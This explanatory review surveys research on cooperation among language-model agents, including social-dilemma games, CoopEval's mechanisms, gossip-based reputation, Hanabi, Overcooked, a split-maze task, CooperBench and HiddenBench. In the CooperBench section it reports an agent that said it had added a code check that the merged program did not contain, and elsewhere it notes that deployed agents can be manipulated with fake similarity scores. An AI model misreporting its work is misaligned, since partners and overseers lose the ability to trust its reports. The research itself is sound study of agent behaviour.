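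When asked separately during the game, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy would earn more at each level of risk, but they paid almost the same amount at every level. A player who badly wanted to avoid losing everything might pay even at low risk, so these answers are weaker evidence than the payments at zero risk.

Huynh and colleagues also placed each model among five scripted partners who always paid 0 or always paid 4. In both cases, the model's payments could not change whether the pool reached 120. Qwen3 and Grok still paid between 8 and 16 units per game after the outcome was settled. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of these payments may be due to poor arithmetic.

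Testing a model only with copies of itself could miss such weaknesses. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3 agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3 usually contributed nothing in the last round, and the Gemini agents contributed exactly equal shares, which left no surplus to cover the gap. As with Melting Pot's agents, success with familiar partners did not carry over to new ones.

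### What a payoff means to a model

Experimenters pay human players so that choices in the game have consequences. A model receives no money, and its payoff is only a number in its prompt. Whether it should maximize that number depends on the prompt's other instructions, which differ widely between experiments.

| Experiment | What the prompt told agents to want |
|---|---|
| Public goods game with two groups | No stated goal |
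| Public goods game with three players | A cooperative or selfish personality |
| Donor game | The most units for oneself, with survival for the richest half |
| GovSim | Wording meant to encourage neither greed nor cooperation |
| Collective-risk game | No stated goal, or only one's own cash |

The collective-risk study is the most direct test of how much this matters. Huynh and colleagues first replaced loaded words such as "disaster" with neutral ones and removed the game's name. In another version, they kept the neutral wording and told agents that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows what an agent paid on average out of its 40 units.

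| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, own cash stated | 10% risk, own cash stated | 90% risk, own cash stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

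Neutral wording changed little, but stating the goal almost eliminated payments by Claude and Gemini when the risk was zero, and cut Qwen3's by nearly three-quarters. These models could evidently work out that paying was pointless once the prompt stated the goal. Without it, they may have treated reaching the target as the task, since the original prompt stated that the group "must" reach it. But the neutral version also dropped that kind of language, so the word "must" alone can't explain the payments.

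Even with a stated goal, Grok went on paying, and Claude and Gemini still paid the full equal share when the risk was only 10 percent. Huynh and colleagues tested only a selfish goal, so we can't tell from their results whether any clear goal would have had the same effect. An instruction to maximize the group's payoff would have been a useful comparison, because it also makes payment pointless at zero risk.

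In the three-player game, the assigned character had a similarly large effect. Agents assigned a selfish character contributed about 2 percent of the time with Claude, 1 percent with Mistral and never with GPT-4o. The same researchers multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or 10, which leaves the better choice unchanged. For people, larger payoffs mean more money, but for the models the scaling changed only the numbers in the prompt. When the numbers were smaller, GPT-4o became more selfish and Mistral Large became more cooperative.

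These results weaken any claim that a model is cooperative or selfish by nature. o1-mini may have kept its tokens in the two-group game because it interpreted the goal as maximizing its own earnings, as an economist would. The prompt neither confirmed nor ruled out that reading. The difference between o1-mini and Llama is still informative because both received the same prompt, but it may reflect how they interpreted the task.

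### Games the models have read about

The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game appear in many textbooks, articles and websites, so a model may recognize the game and repeat the standard solution, or the behavior it has read about, without reasoning from the payoffs. Vallinder and Hughes warn that a game may be more common in one model's training data than in another's, which would make comparisons between models misleading.

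Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 took part in two of the experiments above. Both almost always refused to cooperate in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, where refusing is the well-known answer, yet paid heavily in the less familiar collective-risk game when paying was pointless. They may have memorized the answer to the first game, but differences in the prompts and the length of the games could also have contributed.

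A better test is to keep the payoffs and change the story. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues usually told the models that they were playing a "public goods game". In another version, they described a community project in which members made investments and chose between an "Independent" and an "Accountable" group. Llama's average contribution barely changed, from 18.7 to 18.8 tokens. The share of o1-mini's contributions of 5 tokens or fewer fell from 69 to 46 percent, but o1-mini still cooperated far less than Llama.

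They concluded that the wording had not changed the main behavior. The new version ran only once for o1-mini, which is too little evidence to tell whether this holds for that model. The new story also kept the payoff formula and the punishment tokens, so a model could still recognize the game, and it invited agents to consider the community's success. If o1-mini did become more cooperative, that invitation could explain the change just as well as the unfamiliar story could.

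GovSim gives stronger evidence that wording matters. Its fishery, pasture and river scenarios follow the same equations, but models did better with the fishery than with the other two. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to track only one quantity, whereas shepherds have to think about both sheep and grass. Overgrazed pastures are at least as famous an example as overfished lakes, so familiarity with the example is unlikely to explain the difference on its own.

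Huynh and colleagues' neutral prompt goes further than the community story because it removed the game's name. At both low and high risk, the models still paid about as much on average as before, except Grok, which overpaid even more. The tendency to pay an equal share therefore doesn't depend on seeing the words "collective-risk social dilemma". Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna also kept this tendency when two phrases that hinted at an equal split were deleted, but Qwen3's payments rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units. A model could still recognize the game by its structure after any of these changes.

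The large gap between Llama and o1-mini persisted under every change of payoffs and wording that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried. The models' weak response to the size of the risk also persisted under most rewordings. Claims about which models are the most cooperative are less robust. GPT-4o had the best record in GovSim, contributed consistently in the public goods game and was the only one of nine models to cooperate in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, but its agents grew steadily less generous in the donor game. How cooperative it appeared depended on the game and on the prompt's instructions.

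Scores from these games could still help in choosing models, even if the models recognize every game. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) makes a claim of this kind in its title. For scores to predict team performance, models that play differently need only work differently in teams as well. The prediction would not by itself show that cooperation was the reason, since a more capable model might do better at both games and teamwork.

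## CoopEval: testing what restores cooperation

An agent that is maximizing only its own points should defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, as most of the newer models did. Prompting or training models to be kinder helps only if the people who deploy them want kind agents. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues changed the game instead. They told every agent to maximize its own points, then tested four additions to the game, called mechanisms, that can make cooperation earn the most points.

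### The four games

CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma is the donation game from the first section, in which each player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2. In the public goods game, three players start with 1 point each and the multiplier is 1.5, so each ends with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both choose 5, each earns 5, but either could earn 6 by dropping to 4. The other would then do better at 3, and the undercutting continues until both charge 2 and earn 2.

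In the trust game, an investor has already given a business partner $1 and decides whether to add another $4. The business quadruples the money. The partner decides whether to split the proceeds equally, without knowing whether the investor added the $4. If the investor adds the money and the partner shares, each gets $10. But the partner could keep the whole $20, so a selfish partner never shares. An investor who expects this keeps the $4, and both end with $4.

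The prompts left the games unnamed and labeled the actions A0, A1 and so on, to discourage models from repeating memorized answers. In one response reproduced in the paper, Gemini still identified the game as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma".

### Why a selfish player would cooperate

In repeated play, the same agents have an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round, and they can see what happened in the last three rounds. Suppose a partner in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. The game lasts five rounds on average, so an agent that always cooperates can expect 2 points per round, or 10 in total. An agent that defects immediately can expect 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, or 7 in total. If cooperating takes c points from an agent and gives its partner b points, always cooperating with such a partner earns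 at least as many points as defecting when the chance of another round is at least c/b, which is 50 percent here.

Under the reputation mechanism, agents change partners every round but can see how their new partner has played. A defector may therefore lose the cooperation of agents it has never met. But a player who refuses to help a known cheat also has a defection on its record, and it loses cooperation too if others hold that against it. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested a second version that also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved in their own past games.

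A mediator is a program that follows a public plan and can play for any agent that delegates its decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. If the partner delegates, an agent gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for the agent, as a selfish agent would have done anyway, so delegating never lowers the agent's score.

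A contract sets payments between players that depend on their actions. For example, two players in the prisoner's dilemma could agree that a player who defects pays the other 2 points.

| Your payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| You defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| You cooperate, with the contract | 2 | 2 |
| You defect, with the contract | 1 | 1 |

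Whatever the partner does, the contract changes defecting from earning 1 point more than cooperating to earning 1 point less. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation dominant, and if both players cooperate, neither pays. Punishment in Fehr and Gächter's experiment destroyed tokens, but a contract only moves points from one player to another.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, then all of them voted for any proposals they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. A contract took effect only if every agent then signed it.

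Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repeated play, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so an agent that expects the others to defect may have good reason to do the same.

### How well the mechanisms worked

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They ran every combination of models three times in each game, except under reputation, where partners change anyway. They rescaled the average payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The paper gives the averages on this scale, and the scores for single games below are converted from its payoffs in points.

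| Mechanism | Average | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Repeated play | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
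| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. That includes Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning, so free-riding is not limited to reasoning models.

Contracts and mediation probably did best because they require less trust. Under repeated play, cooperating benefits a player only if the partner responds to it, but once both players have signed a good contract, it benefits them whatever the partner does. The difference was largest in the public goods game, where repeated play achieved only a third of the possible gain. As in the human experiments without punishment, withholding a contribution hurts the other contributor as well as the free-rider. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of this game, when there was no earlier defection to respond to.

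Reputation worked much less well than it could in theory. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, and they did worse when they could see more of the past. Raising the chance of another round from 70 to 90 percent should have made a good reputation more valuable, but with the simpler record, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.54 to 1.32 points. Tewolde and colleagues suspect the models handle long histories poorly. That explanation is more plausible than selfishness, since selfish agents would have earned more by cooperating.

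As a check, Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, where cooperation depends on trust rather than sacrifice. The same records worked almost perfectly there, raising agents' average score from 3.7 out of 5 points without a mechanism to at least 4.9 with either kind of reputation. Models were apparently much better at using a record for reassurance than for reward and punishment.

### Differences between models and opponents

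| Average score | No mechanism | Repeated play | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

These scores measure what a model earned, which can differ from how much it cooperated. A model can score above 1 by exploiting its partners or by collecting payments from them under a contract. GPT-4o scored below zero without a mechanism because it cooperated about half the time in three of the four games and its partners exploited it. It also did badly with a mediator. In some cases it worked out that delegating was the best choice but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

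Claude's low score under contracts comes mainly from the public goods game, where it averaged less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Tewolde and colleagues say it is sometimes too nice to partners who defect. But the estimate is very uncertain, and Claude did better once the simulated population contained fewer defectors.

That simulation started with equal shares of all six models and repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more, as if users were switching to them. With repeated play, mediation or contracts, the average score rose to at least 0.99. Without a mechanism, it fell to 0.02 as the more cooperative agents died out. A model's rank could change considerably. In one public goods simulation with contracts, Qwen went from second-best earner to second-worst. Because the simulation reused the results of the earlier games, it shows which models would spread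 but doesn't test whether any model would learn to cooperate.

### Telling agents that they think alike

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, the prompt told each agent how similar its partner's reasoning was to its own, without changing the payoffs or the number of rounds. Most models cooperated if the similarity was high enough.

Suppose two agents both plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting. It expects its partner to make the same switch with probability s. Defecting saves the cost c for certain but loses the benefit b with probability s, so it lowers the agent's expected payoff if s is greater than c/b, which is 50 percent in this game. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one agent's decision does not cause the other's.

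The six models that went from full defection to full cooperation completed the change at similarity scores of 60 to 80 percent. When the experimenters raised the benefit of having a cooperative partner, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully starting at scores of 10 to 30 percent, as the formula suggests. But GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent and never at 100 percent.

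The source of the score had surprisingly little effect on whether the models cooperated. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the prompt said that the score compared random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma were mostly unaffected by such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100 percent. Anyone able to show a deployed agent a high score could therefore mislead it.

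The researchers also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to other benchmarks. Scores based on a difficult knowledge test were low, and the agents almost always defected, but scores based on moral choices or personality questions were high, and the agents achieved about 72 percent of the possible gain. The paper ranks this result just above mediation, but it compares a result from the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's average over four games. Similarity signals did worse than both mediation (0.83) and repeated play (0.77) in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, although the two studies used different models.

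### Gossip as reputation

CoopEval gave agents an accurate record of past play. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents instead told each other what had happened. They played a donation game, alternating between giving and receiving and never meeting the same partner twice. Only the recipient saw whether the donor had helped, and it then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. In an earlier system, from *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), an agent with gossip to share chose one listener to tell.

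A selfish donor has a reason to help if future donors will refuse anyone with a bad reputation. The donor gives up c points now to protect a benefit of b points in the next round. If the agent values a point in the next round at γ times a point now, helping is worthwhile when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. The threshold is the same in repeated play, but here strangers carry out the punishment. In the prompt, γ was 0.99 and each agent's goal was to maximize its own long-term payoff.

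| Share of donors who helped | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

These agents believed that the game would continue indefinitely. If agents know which round is the last, a selfish donor will refuse to help in that round because its reputation no longer matters. That removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first round. When the last round was known, the models that Zhu and colleagues classed as reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip, while some of the others kept helping. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives, not less cooperative in general. The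 comparison between the two versions of DeepSeek is less clear-cut, since both refused without gossip and nearly always helped with it in the indefinite game.

Gossip also worked when some agents tried to abuse it. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two cheats, because they compared the messages with their own experience.

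Reputation worked far better here than in CoopEval, but the studies differ in several ways. CoopEval mixed strong and weak models, and punishing an unreliable player can damage the punisher's own record. Its agents also had to interpret lists of past moves, whereas the agents here read gossip about what others thought of a player. The wording of the gossip seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good, and several models did worse even then.

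### Helping only when it pays

A high score in CoopEval is evidence that a model can recognize when cooperation serves its own interests. The same models that achieved most of the possible gain with contracts achieved almost none without a mechanism. The models' explanations fit this pattern, though stated reasons are weaker evidence than choices. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the explanations. The most common reasons concerned the agent's own payoff and equilibrium play, while a wish to beat the other player or to reduce inequality almost never appeared.

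A model that helps only when it benefits from helping can therefore do very well, while one that helps regardless may lose points to its partners. GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated without an incentive, and it scored the lowest. It is a poor example of kindness because it chose randomly in other games, but a generous model would have lost points in the same way.

This is a reasonable way to score agents if the aim is to find rules that work even among selfish ones, as it was for Tewolde and colleagues. It is much less useful for predicting what an agent will do when helping doesn't affect its own payoff, as in Yadav and colleagues' task without the sharing bonus.

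## Benchmarks in which the partners share one goal

In CoopEval, each agent played for its own points, so refusing to cooperate could be the sensible choice. Other benchmarks score the partners as a team, so a poor result usually indicates a lack of skill.

### Cooking together

Carroll and colleagues introduced Overcooked-AI in 2019 as a simplified version of a popular video game. Two cooks make and serve onion soup, and each serving adds 20 points to their shared score, as *CausalPlan* (2025) explains. The game has five standard kitchens, which require different kinds of coordination. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes Cramped Room as a small kitchen with one pot, where the cooks mainly have to keep the pot in use and stay out of each other's way. In Forced Coordination, one cook can reach the ingredients and dishes and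 the other can reach the pots and the serving point, so they have to pass things across a counter.

In the other four kitchens, each cook can reach all they need to make a soup, so a team can score well without the cooks helping each other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) paired leading agents with people and found that the partners relied very little on each other's actions. Earlier work had called these agents cooperative because of their high scores.

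*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes cooperation unavoidable by splitting the kitchen between two language-model agents. One has the ingredients, the dishes, a chopping board and a blender, and the other has the pot, the oven and the delivery point. They share only a counter, and only one of them is given the recipe. An agent that needs something sends its partner a list of requested actions.

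The benchmark has 30 recipes at six levels of difficulty, and harder recipes require more joint steps. GPT-4o, the best of ten models, completed 94 percent of the recipes at the first level, 68 percent at the third and 4 percent at the sixth. Ten human participants were close to perfect at every level. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

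Sun and colleagues also checked whether each request and each response brought the dish closer to completion. Most of the larger models were better at responding to requests than at making them, and a response was usually wrong if the request was wrong. The models seemed to lose track of what the recipe needed next. Models that had failed at a later step did much better when Sun and colleagues moved that step to the start of the recipe.

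No agent can finish a dish alone in the split kitchen, so it can't test whether an agent would offer help that the task doesn't require. *Beyond Task Success*, an extension presented at the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, added kitchens where either agent could do all the work alone. Help in these kitchens only makes the work more efficient, and an agent has to notice when its partner could use it. Researchers can then measure how often agents offer help, how quickly they respond to requests, and whether the help benefits the team.

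Across three families of models, teams often finished the dish despite redundant actions and late or unfulfilled requests. A benchmark that counted only finished dishes would have missed these problems. However, an agent may sometimes serve the team better by ignoring a partner's request, because helping takes time and its own step may be more urgent.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) removed requests altogether. Both agents could reach every station and knew the full recipe, but they couldn't send each other messages. Every method tested delivered the dish in almost every episode, so the paper compared methods by the number of dishes they delivered in 50 steps.

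### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5. The score is the sum of the highest cards on the stacks, so a perfect game earns 25 points. A player can use a turn to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain color or number. The team has only eight tokens to use for hints and can survive only two misplayed cards, according to the rules in *LLM-Hanabi* (2025).

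Because hints are scarce, players have to infer more from each hint than its literal meaning. If the red 1 hasn't been played and a teammate points out a single red card, that card is probably the red 1, although the hint didn't mention a number. The game therefore tests whether players can work out what their teammates know and why they chose a particular hint.

Agents trained specially for Hanabi scored about 24 points when paired with copies of themselves but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Reasoning models generally scored above 13, and the others below 10. When a team mixed two models, its score fell between the scores each model achieved with copies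 of itself, so the language models handled unfamiliar partners better than the specially trained agents did.

The way a researcher presents the game can also lower the score. DeepSeek R1 averaged 14.2 points in pairs with a simple prompt, but 6 in an earlier benchmark.

### Two halves of a maze

The maze task in *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) lets agents say anything to each other, whereas Hanabi restricts what players may communicate. Two agents have to find their way through a six-by-six maze whose shortest route takes seven to nine steps on average. Each agent receives a text map with about half of the squares hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents have up to 50 turns to talk and must agree on every move. Another model then extracts the route from the conversation, and a program checks it against the real maze.

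A team that doesn't reach the goal can still earn part of the credit:

score = (a − b) ÷ a

Here a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance from the team's last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route is eight steps and the team stops two steps from the goal, it scores 0.75. A team that ends up farther from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

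Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models in three conditions. In the first, a single agent received the complete map, and about half of the models solved nearly every maze. In the second, a single agent received both incomplete maps, and about a third of the models did significantly worse. In the third, two copies of the same model each received one of the incomplete maps. Nearly all models did worse in pairs than alone.

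The single agent in the second condition had to combine the same two maps as the pair, so an inability to combine them can't explain the gap. The pair had to combine them through conversation, but the single agent could also review its solution before submitting it, which may account for part of its advantage.

In one failed conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second gave them as column and row. The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) were the same in both systems, so neither agent detected the mismatch. They went on to exchange information about different squares as if they were the same one.

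The gap was especially large for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Davidson and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the paper's first version that some distilled models solved mazes well alone but failed almost completely in certain pairings.

When two different models worked together, the result often depended on which one spoke first.

| Stronger and weaker model | Two copies of the stronger | Stronger one starts | Weaker one starts | Two copies of the weaker |
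|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| o3 and GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Grok-3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Grok-3 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The opening messages may explain this. In one example, o3 listed every square on its map by row and column, stated where the numbering began and asked for the squares it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini only described the squares next to the start. When GPT-4.1 mini sent the first message, o3 partly copied its style, despite being the stronger model, and planned one move at a time instead of establishing the whole map.

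To test how much the opening matters, Davidson and colleagues let o3 start the conversation with GPT-4.1 mini, then replaced o3 with a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini. A single message from o3 raised the score substantially. Since o3 had seen only half the maze, it couldn't have revealed the full route, and its main contribution was a clear system for naming squares. Bringing in o3 after two weak models had started talking helped less, especially if it joined late. The weaker models could evidently work together much better once another model had settled how to describe the maze.

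### Two programmers and one repository

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives pairs of agents a more realistic job. In each of its 652 tasks, the two agents must each add a different feature to a real open-source program. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same parts of the code. Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on its own copy of the program. The agents can message each other at any time but can't look at each other's files.

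When both agents have finished, software merges their changes and resolves trivial conflicts, such as differences in formatting. The pair passes only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. Each agent has its own feature to deliver, so their goals are not quite identical, but neither can pass by breaking the other's work.

When working in pairs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half as many as when a single agent built both features. Across all agents tested, Khatua and colleagues put the average drop at 30 percent. They call this the "curse of coordination" and contrast it with human teams, but their experiment compared pairs of agents with single agents, not with pairs of programmers. A single agent sees both assignments and never has to merge two versions. Human programmers who couldn't see each other's files might also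 do worse when they split the work.

The agents used up to a fifth of their steps to communicate. With most models, this reduced the number of conflicting edits, especially when an agent sent a plan in its first turn. Conflicts occurred in 29 percent of the runs with such a plan and 51 percent of the others. But messaging didn't significantly raise the share of tasks that pairs passed. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed which values their code should use. Their edits merged without conflict, but the program failed.

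Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts to find the causes.

| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | An agent announced its work, but its partner acted as if that work didn't exist | 42% |
| Broken commitments | An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% |
| Poor communication | Agents didn't share plans, answer questions or give useful updates | 26% |

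In one broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported doing so, but the merged program didn't contain the check. The partner had no way to find this out before the merge. In another attempt, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer. The shares in the table are approximate because they depend on the researchers' interpretation of a small sample.

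On 46 tasks, success fell from 69 percent with two agents to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four. If each additional agent brought another feature, the merged program also had more tests to pass, which would lower the success rate even if the agents coordinated just as well. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams on simulated physical tasks, found a smaller decline in average success across all its models, from 49 percent with two agents to 43 percent with four. The strongest models' success rates changed comparatively little as teams grew. These models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an overall success rate of 85 percent.

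Newer results on the coding tasks suggest that pairs can avoid much of the loss if they organize their work. CooperBench (May 2026) reported that pairs sharing a code repository passed 51 percent of the tasks, while single agents passed 56 percent. Teams with a leader, a common task list and a shared notepad passed 61 percent. They still passed 62 percent without the part of the setup that the report calls the protocol, so the protocol apparently wasn't what helped.

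In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents respond to repeated problems by making binding rules, such as requiring review of certain changes. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent passed 26, an ordinary pair of agents passed 13, and a pair using the new system passed 28. The pair using the system clearly did better than the ordinary pair, but its two-task lead over the single agent could easily be due to chance.

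Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If no agent could pass those, a rate of 25 percent on the full set corresponds to about 35 percent on the remaining 469. Excluding them raises the original agents' scores but doesn't change the ratio between pairs and single agents, because the broken tasks would have lowered both results by the same proportion.

### Facts spread over a group

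The agents in the maze could see from the question marks that they were missing information, but people in a meeting often have no such warning. In 1985, the psychologists Stasser and Titus began to study this problem using what they called hidden profiles. In a hidden profile, all members of a group know certain facts that favor a wrong choice, and each member also knows something the others don't. The group can find the right answer only by combining these separate facts.

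*Consilience* (2026) summarizes a 2012 analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of many such experiments. Groups spent much more time discussing facts that everybody knew than facts known to only one member. They were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the complete information.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turned the method into a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents must choose where to go in an emergency. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels and supplies, and that East Town, beyond a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to it. From these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

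Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river level is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire is blocking the truck. Each fact reveals little alone, but the first two together show that the bridge will flood, and the other two suggest that the tunnel is blocked. That leaves North Hill, which the agents can still reach by its driveway.

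HiddenBench is the shared-goal test that most closely resembles the task by Yadav and colleagues, because agents in both lose nothing by sharing a fact. However, agents in the Yadav task can ask for the information they need, while an agent in HiddenBench doesn't know that the others have facts it lacks.

Li and colleagues first tested people and GPT-4.1 on three tasks, then tested 15 models on all 65. The table shows how often participants chose correctly.

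| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Average of 15 models, 65 tasks | 8–22%, depending on the model | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

In the first three tasks, discussion closed about 54 percent of the gap between scores with partial and complete information for people, but only 31 percent for GPT-4.1. On the full benchmark, it closed 59 percent of the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, and none of it for GPT-5 nano. Models that did well when given all the facts were not reliably better at pooling them. Low scores before discussion are partly due to the design, because GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that the model usually got wrong with partial information and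 right with complete information.

To find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues made every agent post everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4 to 93 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17 to 98 percent. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the original groups must have failed mainly because their agents never shared important facts.

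Asking agents to share information was much less effective than forcing them to. In the three original tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23 percent to 37 percent when its agents learned that they had different information, and to 47 percent when they were told to share all of it. Li and colleagues concluded that sharing alone isn't enough, but their experiment with forced sharing is evidence against that. A likelier explanation is that agents told to share everything still left facts out or mentioned them too late. However, the two experiments used partly different tasks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

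Groups also tended to agree too early. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to disagree with the others, accuracy rose from 23 to 49 percent. The same change cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89 to 31 percent, probably because its agents were already exchanging the important facts and the dissenter only hindered them. A fixed procedure raised accuracy for every model Li and colleagues tried it on. Each agent first had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong, then sum up the evidence before voting. On the 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4 to 80 percent for GPT-4.1, from 17 to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 4 to 74 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, although nobody had told the agents that their information differed.

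## The zero-cost helping task: rules and results

In Yadav and colleagues' zero-cost task, a public directory shows who holds each piece of information, so agents, unlike those in HiddenBench, know whom to ask. Each agent also has its own work to finish and earns its own revenue.

### The rules

Ten copies of one language model play employees of a fictional company.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
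| Agents | 10 |
| Rounds | 20 |
| Pieces of information | 100 |
| Open tasks per agent | 2 at all times |
| Pieces needed per task | 4, drawn at random from the 100 |
| Revenue per task | $10,000 |
| Messages and transfers | Free and unlimited |

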